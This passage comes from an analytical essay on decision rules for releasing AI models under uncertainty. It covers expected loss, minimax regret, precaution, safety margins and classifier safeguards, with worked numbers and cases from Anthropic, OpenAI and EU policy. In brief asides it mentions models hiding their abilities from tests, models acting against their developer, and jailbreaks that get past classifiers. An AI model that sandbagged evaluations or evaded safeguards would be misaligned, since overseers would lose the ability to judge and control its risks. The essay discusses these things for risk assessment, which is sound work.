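The Bayesian is still right that uncertainty about p doesn't excuse the developer from defending its choice. If it releases the model untested, it needs grounds for thinking that p is below 0.1%, and a regulator can ask for them without asking for an exact figure. But the evidence may not show whether p is above or below 0.1%. If p could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, maximality doesn't help the developer choose between holding the model and releasing it. It permits both, even though release has an expected value of −99.1 at the top of the range.

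## Minimax regret: testing enough to limit the worst mistake

Unlike maximality, maximin and minimax regret give the developer a definite answer without using p. Under both rules, the developer judges an option by how badly it could turn out. Maximin measures this by the outcome itself, and minimax regret by how far the outcome falls short of the best the developer could have done.

### Maximin and the perfect test

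Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the running example, the worst outcome of releasing the model is −1,000 and the worst outcome of holding it is 0, so the developer holds it. Suppose someone offers a perfect test for a fee of 0.01. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer will hold it and end up with −0.01, which is worse than the 0 from holding it without a test. A developer who follows maximin should therefore refuse the test at any price above zero.

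Savage raised this objection in 1954. *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) recounts that he called maximin "utterly untenable for statistics" because someone who follows it may ignore even extensive evidence.

Maximin can also lead to reckless choices. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that if every option goes badly in one state, a trivial difference within that state can settle the choice. Suppose a rival may be about to cause a catastrophe. If it does, the loss is 2,000 if the developer holds its own model and 1,999 if the developer releases it, because release brings a benefit of 1 first. These are the worst outcomes of each choice, so a developer who follows maximin would release the model untested. That would reduce the loss by 1 if the rival causes the catastrophe, but risk a loss of 1,000 if it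 doesn't.

### Measuring the mistake instead of the outcome

In 1951, Savage proposed comparing each result with the best one available in the same state. The gap between them is the regret. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release untested | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
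| Hold untested | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run the original test and release after a pass | 0.1 | 50 | 50 |
| Run a perfect test and release after a pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regret of an option that includes a test is an average over the test's possible results. A safe model fails the original test 10% of the time, and the developer then loses the benefit of 1, so the regret is 0.1. A dangerous model passes 5% of the time and then causes a loss of 1,000, so the regret is 50.

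Savage's objection to maximin doesn't apply here, because the perfect test lowers the largest regret from 1 to 0, so it is worth up to 1 to the developer. The doomed world isn't a problem either, because holding the model in that world has a regret of only 1, compared with 1,000 for releasing a dangerous model.

The original test is useless under minimax regret, though it was worth 0.39 under the expected-loss calculation. The developer no longer multiplies the loss from missed dangers by the 1% chance that the model is dangerous.

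Testers can usually exchange one kind of error for the other. If they set a stricter pass mark, fewer dangerous models pass and more safe ones fail. The largest regret is whichever is greater of αB, from false alarms, and βL, from misses. When βL is greater, the testers can reduce the largest regret by making the pass mark stricter, and when αB is greater they can reduce it by relaxing the mark. They can do no better than the point where

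αB = βL.

The best miss rate is therefore αB/L. If the false-alarm rate α is 10% and L is 1,000 times B, the best miss rate is one in 10,000. The developer needs to know L relative to B to calculate this, but not p.

Medical researchers usually choose their error rates differently. When they compare a new treatment with the standard one, they by convention accept a 5% chance of wrongly preferring the new treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it (Manski, 2026). In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski, an economist, objects that the theory of hypothesis testing provides no reason for these numbers, and that researchers who use them ignore how much harm each error does. If AI testers accepted a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, the regret would be 0.05 for a safe model and 100 for a dangerous one.

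### Manski and Tetenov's way of sizing a trial

In *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov (2015) use minimax regret to decide how many patients a medical trial needs. Doctors will use the trial's result to choose between two treatments, and chance may lead them to the worse one. For any pair of true success rates, the regret is the probability of that mistake multiplied by the difference between the two rates. Manski and Tetenov choose the smallest trial that keeps the largest regret, over all pairs of rates, within a tolerance ε. They suggest setting ε at the smallest difference that doctors would consider worth acting on.

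A trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe Covid-19 shows how the calculation works. About 100 patients received the drugs and 100 received standard care. Suppose 25% of patients die under standard care and 15% with the drugs. According to *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (Manski and Tetenov, 2020), a trial of this size followed by a conventional significance test would lead doctors to stay with standard care 57.4% of the time. That mistake would result in 10 extra deaths per 100 patients, so the regret is 0.574 × 0.10, or about 0.057. If the drugs lowered mortality only to 20%, doctors would make the mistake more often, 86.8% of the time, but the regret would be smaller, at 0.043.

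Over all possible death rates, the largest regret is 0.071 when doctors rely on the significance test. It falls to 0.012 if they simply choose the treatment that did better in the trial. To do as well with the significance test, the researchers would need about 4,000 patients in each group instead of 100.

The 2015 paper gives similar comparisons for other tolerances. For a tolerance of one percentage point, 145 patients per group are enough if doctors choose the treatment that did better, compared with 3,488 if they require significance at the 5% level. For five percentage points, the figures are 6 and 138 patients per group.

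Manski and Tetenov (2019), in *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, applied the method to MSLT-II, a large trial for patients with melanoma, a skin cancer. The trial compared surgery to remove patients' lymph nodes with leaving the nodes in place and monitoring them. Its investigators used a conventional calculation of statistical power and assigned 971 patients to surgery and 968 to observation. Manski and Tetenov, who also took the side effects of surgery into account, concluded that 244 in each group, about a quarter as many, would have been enough for a nearly optimal choice.

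Minimax regret still works for AI testing, but it no longer leads to small samples. The small samples in medical trials come largely from treating the two possible mistakes alike, which is reasonable when either treatment might be better by a few percentage points. In the running example, one mistake is a thousand times as bad as the other. A medical trial also records the outcome that matters, such as deaths, whereas an AI developer can't run a trial in which catastrophes happen and has to rely on a test with a detection rate q.

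### The method applied to the running example

Suppose, as before, that q is 5% and the whole programme fails 10% of safe models, and that the developer will tolerate a largest regret of 0.1B. False alarms already use up that tolerance when the model is safe. When it is dangerous, the developer needs

(0.95)^n × L ≤ 0.1.

At L = 1,000 this takes 180 attempts, and at L = 1,000,000 it takes 315. As with expected loss, each tenfold increase in L adds about 45 attempts. Two people whose estimates of p differed by a factor of a thousand would still agree on 180 attempts if they accepted the same q, false-alarm rate and ratio of L to B. A developer that counted only its own loss of 50, instead of the public's 1,000, would stop after 122.

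The 180 attempts cost 0.018, which brings the largest regret to about 0.118. Including this cost doesn't change the best number of attempts, because fewer would increase the regret from missed dangers and more would add cost without reducing the largest regret.

More attempts can't bring the regret below the 0.1 that comes from false alarms. To reduce it further, the testers would have to check alarms more carefully. If they checked no alarms, and each attempt had its own 1% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the best number of attempts at L = 1,000 would be about 140. The largest regret would then be about 0.76, not far below the regret of 1 that the developer could have by holding the model back without testing it.

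The number of attempts needed is also very sensitive to q. If q could be as low as 1%, the developer would need 917 attempts, which would cost 0.09. If q could be as low as 0.1%, it would need 9,206 attempts, which would cost 0.92 and push the largest regret just above 1. The developer should then hold the model without testing it. A developer who uses minimax regret plans for the lowest q it considers possible, instead of averaging over the possible values as in the earlier calculation with unknown q. If it thinks q could be zero, no number of attempts is enough.

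### A danger that the test cannot find

Suppose the model is in one of three states: safe, dangerous in a way the test can detect, or dangerous in a way that lets it pass every time. The table gives the regrets at L = 1,000, leaving out the cost of testing.

| | Safe | Dangerous, detectable | Dangerous, undetectable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold untested | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Release after 180 clean attempts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
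| Release untested with probability 1/1,001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The last row is a lottery between releasing the model and holding it. Decision theorists often allow lotteries because a small chance of releasing the model slightly reduces the regret of holding a safe one. For any B and L, the best lottery releases the model with probability B/(B + L), which gives a regret of BL/(B + L) in every state. The test can't improve on this, for the following reason.

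1. Let a be the chance that the developer ends up releasing the model if it is safe. The regret in that state is (1 − a)B.
2. An undetectably dangerous model passes at least as often as a safe one. A developer who is no keener to release after a fail than after a pass will therefore release the dangerous model with a probability of at least a, and the regret in that state is at least aL.
3. If a equals B/(B + L), the first regret is BL/(B + L) and the second is at least that much. A smaller a raises the first regret and a larger a raises the lower limit on the second.
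4. So the largest regret can't fall below BL/(B + L), which the developer could already reach by lottery without testing.

The test therefore has no value to a developer following minimax regret. This is also true if the developer refuses to use lotteries, since holding the model has a largest regret of 1 with or without the test.

The proof does not depend on how likely the undetectable danger is. Under expected loss, an undetectable share of 1% reduced the test's value only slightly at L = 1,000. Under minimax regret, the value falls to zero even if only one dangerous model in a billion is undetectable. Choosing by minimax regret is equivalent to assuming a 1-in-1,001 chance of an undetectable danger, which is exactly the break-even probability. The developer could drop the third state as too unlikely to matter, but that would require the kind of probability estimate the rule was meant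 to avoid.

Parmigiani shows that the problem extends beyond this example. Savage had claimed that his objection to maximin did not apply to regret, but Parmigiani proves that for decisions between two final actions, every table with at least three states, whether it lists payoffs or regrets, has some experiment that a follower of the minimax rule would ignore. The developer in the two-state example would pay for tests, but adding a third state is enough to change that.

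Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, defends minimax regret against this criticism. In some cases, someone using maximin would pay for no experiment at all, but there is always a possible experiment that someone using minimax regret would pay for. In the three-state example, that could be a perfect test, which would lower the largest regret from 0.999 to 0. Sadler adds that a Bayesian would also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. One example is the earlier test with a 10% miss rate, which could not change the developer's decision.

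The reply shows that minimax regret is a better rule than maximin, but it helps a developer whose only test is imperfect less. The Bayesian's refusal depends on p and on the undetectable share, so evidence about either could reverse it. Under minimax regret, evidence that undetectable dangers are rare makes no difference. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" in which he had lost faith.

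The rule can still help a developer choose which tests to develop. Suppose a new method, such as examining the model's internal workings, has a 5% chance per attempt of finding the danger that the first test always misses, but wrongly fails a further 10% of safe models. Running 168 attempts of each kind would lower the largest regret from 0.999 to about 0.22, including the cost of the attempts. A developer following minimax regret would therefore pay nothing for more of the old test and up to about 0.8 for the new one. However, someone could then describe a danger that both tests would miss.

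Manski and Tetenov's 2015 paper deals with a similar gap in medicine, where trials often recruit only some of the kinds of patients who will later receive the treatment and may provide no information about the rest. The unsampled share adds regret that a larger trial cannot remove, so this added regret must be smaller than the tolerance. Applied to AI, this means treating "dangerous" as one state and limiting the share of it that testing cannot detect. At L = 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.1, that share must be below one in 10,000. If the developer could show it was at most one in 20,000, 194 attempts would be enough. Testing becomes useful again, but the limit on the share is itself a judgement about probability.

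### Options that nobody chooses

Regret depends on the best available option, so adding an option can change the developer's choice even if the developer doesn't take the new one. Suppose the developer could also send the model to a government laboratory for study. If the model is dangerous, the research leads to better defences, worth 5. If it is safe, the study wastes years, a loss of 10. The table again leaves out the cost of the attempts.

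| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Largest regret without the laboratory | Largest regret with the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release untested | +1 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 |
| Hold untested | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Release after 180 clean attempts | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Send to the laboratory | −10 | +5 | | 11 |

Without the laboratory as an option, the developer should test the model and release it if the results are clean. Adding the laboratory to the options changes the recommendation to holding the model without testing, even though the developer does not intend to use the laboratory.

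Anderson and Zachary prove that this is a general weakness. If an option is best in some state, a planner can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitably designed option. They warn that this lets people manipulate the decision, for example when a planner compares projects from several firms. This is a practical danger, because Britain's National Grid has relied on the rule each year to decide which upgrades to the electricity network to begin.

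Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options, in which the planner prefers y to x when z is unavailable, z to y when x is unavailable, and x to z when y is unavailable. In another example, a planner considers two identical projects whose combined cost is the sum of their separate costs. Each project should go ahead if considered alone, but only one should if they are considered together. A developer's decisions about two models could likewise depend on whether it considers them separately or together.

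Defenders of minimax regret can reply that such effects follow from reasonable principles. The economist Jörg Stoye has set out eight axioms that together imply the rule. One of them, as Anderson and Zachary summarise it, is that if some existing option is at least as good as a new one in each state, the new option can't change the decision unless the planner selects it. A new option that would be the best in some state may still matter, since it changes what the planner could have achieved there. The laboratory does this by raising the best result for a dangerous model from 0 to 5. Minimax regret also satisfies an independence principle from expected utility theory that maximin violates. If a coin toss might hand the decision to a regulator whose choice is already fixed, the developer can decide what to do in the other case as if there were no coin.

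Stoye's axioms show that minimax regret is internally coherent, but the laboratory example still counts against it. Whether or not the laboratory exists, testing is better than holding by 0.9 if the model is safe and worse by 0.1 if it is dangerous. Yet adding the laboratory makes the developer compare testing and holding only in the dangerous state, because both now have a large regret there that the developer can't avoid by choosing between them.

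Anderson and Zachary also show that a developer who chooses by regret can't stop irrelevant options from affecting the decision without, in effect, assigning probabilities. If a planner with at least three options chooses by some continuous function of the regrets, and changing one option never reverses the planner's preference between two others, then the planner must be minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities.

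### Which states go on the list

Changing the list of states can have an even larger effect. In the three-state example, though, the developer could delete the detectable danger, the only one the test can find, without changing the answer, because the answer depends only on the safe state and the undetectable danger.

Anderson and Zachary show that a few states usually determine the result. If a planner chooses n quantities and the costs have a suitably regular shape, at most n + 1 of the listed states matter, which means at most two for a developer choosing a single number, such as the probability of release. They conclude that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely instead on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. As a compromise, they suggest grouping the scenarios around a few central ones and requiring each extreme scenario to be less likely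 than the central one in its group. This needs only rough comparisons of probability.

### Choosing a compute budget for safety research

Gan applies minimax regret to a related AI decision. In the model described earlier, a regulator divides an AI company's computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. In this version, the regulator must commit to fixed shares before it knows how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, whether it also speeds up their development, and whether the danger continues after development ends.

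For each possibility, Gan finds the lowest probability of catastrophe that fixed shares could achieve if the regulator knew that possibility was true. The regret of any choice is how much its probability of catastrophe exceeds that minimum. The regulator chooses the shares whose largest regret across all the possibilities is smallest, within similar limits on lost service and delay to those used before.

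In the main version, customers can use all the computing power that becomes available once development ends. The regulator then assigns 50% to research on stronger models, 14.5% to safety research and the rest to customers. In the ten possibilities where safety research doesn't speed up the development of stronger models, no other split that Gan tested does better. The largest regret, 5.9 percentage points, occurs in a case where safety research does speed up that development. More safety research then causes less delay and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew this could have assigned more to it.

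Gan can therefore measure the value of information without giving a probability to any of the 13 possibilities. Learning for certain whether safety research also speeds up development would lower the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged. A regulator with money for only one investigation should choose the first question. This comparison assumes that the answer is free and always correct, and the result could change if other possibilities were included.

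A choice can have a small regret and still carry a high risk. If the danger continues at full strength after development ends, the chosen shares leave a 99.25% probability of catastrophe, yet their regret is zero because no other shares the regulator could choose would do better. Gan also notes that when every option has a probability of catastrophe close to 100%, the differences between them look small. Measuring regret by the underlying rate of danger, rather than the probability of catastrophe, could lead the regulator to a different choice.

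## Precaution: treating a model as dangerous until danger is ruled out

Minimax regret can permit a very dangerous choice if no other option would be better. Under the precautionary principle, which focuses on the danger itself, people who face a serious threat should not wait for proof before acting against it. For AI, this usually means treating a model as dangerous until someone has ruled out the danger.

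### Weak, strong and catastrophic versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. They agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. A supporter of the expected-loss calculation can accept this without changing any figures, because that calculation doesn't require certainty.

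The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, describes its strong version in *Laws of Fear* (2005) as requiring regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Strong versions often also shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the company, which has to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

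The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), using conditions that John Rawls had set for maximin. People should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the minimum this option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes Pascal's mugger. The conditions also exclude the reckless choice in the last section, where applying maximin meant releasing a model because a loss of 1,999 is better than one of 2,000. People whose only guarantee is that they will lose no more than 1,999 care a great deal about doing better.

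Sunstein also accepts a limited form of precaution. If the worst case is catastrophic and regulators can't say how likely it is, he thinks they may reasonably pay to prevent it, as long as the precaution isn't ruinously expensive and doesn't create a comparable danger.

Daniel Steel, who defends the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), points out that every version must specify three things: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what people should do in response. Disputes about the principle are often about one of these. In the running example, the harm is a loss of 1,000 and the evidence is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. The response could be to hold the model, test it further, or release it with safeguards, and these have very different downsides.

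### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's main objection is that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Releasing a model might cause a catastrophe, but holding it back might delay a medicine or leave the market to a careless rival, which are also possible risks to health and safety. A regulator who applied it to both options would have to prohibit both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they apply the principle only to the risk they are looking at.

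Steel replies that the principle must be applied consistently, so a version of it can justify a precaution only if that version doesn't also forbid the precaution. If a mere possibility of catastrophe counts as sufficient evidence, the principle forbids both release and delay, so the regulator should discard that version and require better evidence. If the evidence has to be a specific and plausible route to catastrophe, testers might be able to describe one for release, such as a novice getting step-by-step help with a pathogen, but none for a three-month delay. In that case, this version supports the delay.

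This answers Sunstein when the risks on one side are much better supported than those on the other. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, who describes a plausible way that delay could also cause mass death. Two consistent regulators could still disagree about whether his scenario is plausible.

Steel also requires a proportionate response, which means choosing one of the precautions that pass the consistency requirement and that gives up no more than necessary. Holding the model in the running example gives up an expected benefit of 0.99. If safeguards that give up 0.05 would remove nearly all of the danger, a regulator following Steel would prefer them to holding the model.

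### Whether it can rank the options

Another objection is that the principle fails as a decision rule. In "The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent" (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson proved that a rule that prefers whichever act is less likely to be fatal conflicts with other reasonable requirements. One is, roughly, that a change in the chance of a fatal outcome can sometimes be traded against a change in ordinary ones. In "On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle" (2019), H. Orri Stefánsson proved related results for two formulations of the principle and concluded that it is hard to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

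In the running example, suppose safeguards would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Holding the model back would lower the chance further, so a developer who always prefers the less dangerous option would hold it back even if it could cure cancer. A developer who allows some benefit to outweigh a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe has to decide how much benefit is enough, which is close to choosing a value for L and doing the expected-loss calculation.

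Stefánsson leaves it open whether his results count against the principle or against the conditions it violates. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied to Peterson in 2017 that the condition about trade-offs is doubtful, because ordinary goods and catastrophes may not be comparable in the way it requires. A more practical reply is that many precautionary rules specify what to do when the evidence is unclear, without ranking the options. For example, a company may apply its stricter protections to any model it can't show to be below a threshold. The impossibility proofs don't apply to such a rule, but the rule doesn't settle how strict the protections should be.

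Precaution can also be part of the calculation. Weitzman called his dismal theorem a "generalized precautionary principle", and *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) defends Weitzman's approach on the grounds that economists who advise governments have a duty to state their uncertainty honestly and to consider the harm each possible error would cause. An analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes because their probability is unknown is in effect treating that probability as zero.

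Allowing for fat-tailed damage can make the estimate several times larger. Frank describes a study by Simon Dietz that put fat-tailed climate damage into a standard economic model and capped the loss at 99% of consumption. The average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was between $224 and $445, depending on the assumptions. The United States government had earlier got about $43 from the same model, though part of the gap comes from its higher discount rate. Frank's approach keeps the calculation's strengths, but also its weaknesses, such as the need to put a value on losing civilisation.

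### Assuming that a threshold has been reached

AI developers began to use precaution as a working rule in 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds and a level of protection for each. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. A model also needed them if Anthropic had not yet found it to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so the burden of proof was on showing that a model was safe.

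Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out the need for ASL-3 protections. It did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore applied ASL-3 as a precaution, and that the question stayed open partly because models take longer to judge the closer they come to a threshold.

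A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, wondered how a model that has reached the threshold differs from one treated as if it had. The protections are the same, but Anthropic continued to evaluate the model it was treating this way and could remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

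Although Anthropic applied one level of protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, its policy still required the company to establish that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. Treating the model as if it had crossed the lower threshold let the company stop debating that question and look for evidence about the higher one, where a clear answer was easier to get.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. A model met OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could, but treated it as High anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the resulting safeguards included refusing prompts that might be meant to help produce a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests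 for experts to review. As the threshold is worded, evidence that the model gives novices no meaningful help would end the presumption that it is High. In practice, OpenAI extended the presumption to gpt-5-thinking, giving the same reason in nearly the same words.

OpenAI then took the same approach to cybersecurity, treating a coding model as High in that field for the first time as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, February 2026). On 7 August 2026, it applied the approach to the next level, Critical. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached that level, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, as it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026).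 Two days later it began releasing the model, but reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

Each of these decisions led to stronger safeguards, and none led the company to withhold the model permanently. The strong version, read strictly, would require withholding it, but Steel's requirement of proportion would not if the safeguards work.

### Dropping the promise to pause

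Precaution is harder to apply when a developer's safeguards are not good enough. Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy and dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. At Anthropic, the presumption of danger can still trigger safeguards, but it no longer stops development when those safeguards are missing and a rival is close.

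In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) found firm commitments in the leading companies' policies to halt or withhold deployment without the required safeguards. But he also cites a provision that allows Anthropic to lower those safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. He regards this as a relaxation of Anthropic's commitments that does nothing to reduce the harm.

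Whether competition justifies releasing the model depends on how the release would affect the rival. Suppose the developer's safeguards would remove only half of the expected loss, leaving 5, and reduce the value of release by 0.05. Releasing the model then has an expected value of 0.99 − 5 − 0.05, or −4.06. Suppose also that if the developer holds the model, there is an even chance that a rival releases an equally dangerous one without safeguards, which gives an expected loss of 5. If the developer's release would keep the rival out, the developer should go ahead, because −4.06 is better than −5. If it would not change the rival's chance of releasing, the expected loss is about 9 with the developer's release and 5 without it. A company that argues from competition therefore needs evidence that its release would displace a more dangerous one. Its rivals can make the same argument, and if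 all of them do, no company pauses.

Mengesha describes experiments on climate cooperation that suggest how easily cooperation can fail. Players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster, which strikes if the group misses a target. When they don't know exactly where the target is, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes, because each expects the others to give less. AI companies likewise disagree about where the dangerous threshold lies and don't know how the others would respond to reaching it. Mengesha suggests that developers, cloud providers and governments file their plans for specified emergencies with a public registry in advance, so each knows what the others intend to do.

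### The European safety margin

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes precaution in its guidance for the whole industry. The chapter is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted. Companies may sign the code as one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules began to apply to new models in August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission starting in August 2026.

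A company that signs the Code recognises the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. It must define levels of risk for each danger and explain how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. The company itself therefore decides when to stop presuming danger, and it must give its reasons in a report to the regulator. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, so that danger can be presumed again if they arise.

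The Code gives no size for the margin. Companies must consider three things when choosing one:

- the danger may grow after the assessment, for example because the model's abilities improve
- the assessment may be wrong, because testers failed to draw out what the model can do or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before
- users may get around the safeguards or switch them off

Where a developer applies a safety margin matters more than how large the margin is. Suppose the developer in the running example requires the probability of danger to be one-tenth of the break-even level. With a detection rate q of 5%, this raises the fewest clean attempts that could justify release from 48 to 93. The margin makes no difference to a developer who follows the expected-loss rule, which already calls for 167 attempts. But if testers have drawn out the model's abilities so poorly that q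 is really 1%, 167 clean attempts leave a 0.21% chance that the model is dangerous, which is twice the break-even level, and release would need 241. A margin on the final probability protects against an error in q only if it is large enough to cover that error, so the developer should apply the margin to q itself.

The company also chooses the criteria for what counts as acceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in risk management an organisation usually sets these criteria first, then analyses the risk and compares the two. They warn that emerging practice in AI safety often departs from established frameworks or may undermine them. A margin offers the public little protection if the company can move the threshold it measures from.

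One provision of the Code reverses the presumption by letting a company treat an older model as safe unless there is reason to doubt it. The company can skip outside evaluation of a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, find at most negligibly higher scores on lightweight tests, and know of no other relevant difference. The reference model can be one that went on sale before the Code appeared and never passed the full assessment, provided that the company understands it well and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

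### Safeguards in place of tests

Precaution is attractive to a developer because it can make an unanswerable question unimportant. Suppose safeguards cost 0.05B and cut the loss from a dangerous model by 99.9%, from 1,000 to 1. The developer applies them without testing the model and releases it. The expected value is

0.99 − (0.01 × 1) − 0.05 = 0.93.

Testing alone was worth about 0.87 when the developer knew that q was 5% and every danger was detectable. The table also includes a plan that combines testing with safeguards. The developer runs 167 attempts, removes the safeguards if the results are clean, and releases the model with safeguards if they aren't.

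| Plan | Every danger is detectable | 1% of dangerous models always pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the model | 0 | 0 |
| Test, and release only if clean | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Release with safeguards, no test | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Test, and remove the safeguards if clean | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Using safeguards without testing does well partly because the developer never holds back a safe model after a false alarm. It also works for people who disagree about p. For any p between 0.01% and 10%, the range over which the committee disagreed earlier, safeguards are worth between 0.95 and 0.75. At each of the three probabilities in the earlier table, that is better than releasing the model untested, holding it, or relying on the original test.

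The second column shows why a presumption of danger can last. Removing the safeguards saves 0.05, so it is worth doing only if the probability of danger falls below about 1 in 20,000. When testers can find every danger, 106 clean attempts are enough. If 1% of dangerous models always pass, the probability never falls that low, no matter how many clean attempts there are.

A developer who already has safeguards in place also has little reason to look for better evidence. A perfect test is worth only 0.06 to that developer, compared with 0.99 to one who would otherwise hold back the model. This may help explain why a precaution adopted for one model tends to carry over to the next.

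The case for relying on safeguards depends on the assumption that they remove 99.9% of the loss. If they removed 99%, they would be worth 0.84, which is less than testing in the first column. At 95% they would be worth 0.44, and below about 90.6% the developer should hold the model. The percentage required also depends on L, because the loss that gets past the safeguards grows in proportion to L. Even at 99.9%, the safeguards can't justify an untested release once L exceeds about 94,000.

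### Who tests the safeguards

The main component of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections is a set of classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information. To build them, Anthropic wrote down which uses were prohibited, which were allowed, and which were allowed but close to dangerous, generated examples of each, and trained language models to tell them apart. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, and an estimate of the burden of these safeguards would have to include both.

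Because a thief with a copy of the model could run it without the classifiers, Anthropic also tightened its security. Two people must authorise access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it. The company limits how fast data can leave its systems, and because the weights are so large, this slows down copying and gives the company more time to notice.

The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic tested the classifiers with red teams and paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. These testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it could fix. It aims to strengthen the classifiers against a new jailbreak within days to weeks, depending on how serious it is.

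A delay of that length matters in the example. If one working jailbreak circulated for two weeks in a year, and misuse attempts were spread evenly over that year, the safeguards would remove about 96% of the loss instead of 99.9%, and their value would fall from 0.93 to 0.55. Attackers would probably concentrate their attempts in those two weeks, which would lower the value further.

The developer can't assume the safeguards are 99.9% effective, so it has to test them, using the same statistics as for testing the model. Suppose the share of attacks that get through equals the share of the loss that remains, and the developer initially considers every share equally likely. After n failed attacks, the expected share is 1/(n + 2). If each attack costs 0.0001, the best number of attacks is about 315, and the value of the safeguards falls to 0.88. Testing the model itself with an unknown q also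 took about 315 attempts and was worth 0.83. The safeguards are worth more only because their cost of 0.05 is smaller than the loss from false alarms. Testers would need about 3,000 failed attacks, costing 0.3, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds.

Testing safeguards has a practical advantage because a red team can imitate the people they are meant to stop, and a successful attack shows the developer what to repair. A clean result from a model that might be hiding its abilities is harder to interpret. But safeguards built against one kind of misuse don't protect against other dangers. The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. If 1% of the expected loss came from something outside their scope, such as the model acting against its developer's wishes, the classifiers could not reduce the expected loss by more than 99%,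 and the developer would still need to test for that danger.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and for using extensive external red teaming. It left open whether the framework would prevent misuse. The post *ChatGPT Agent* called OpenAI's standard for High security controls vague and argued that outsiders have basically no way to disprove a claim to have met it.

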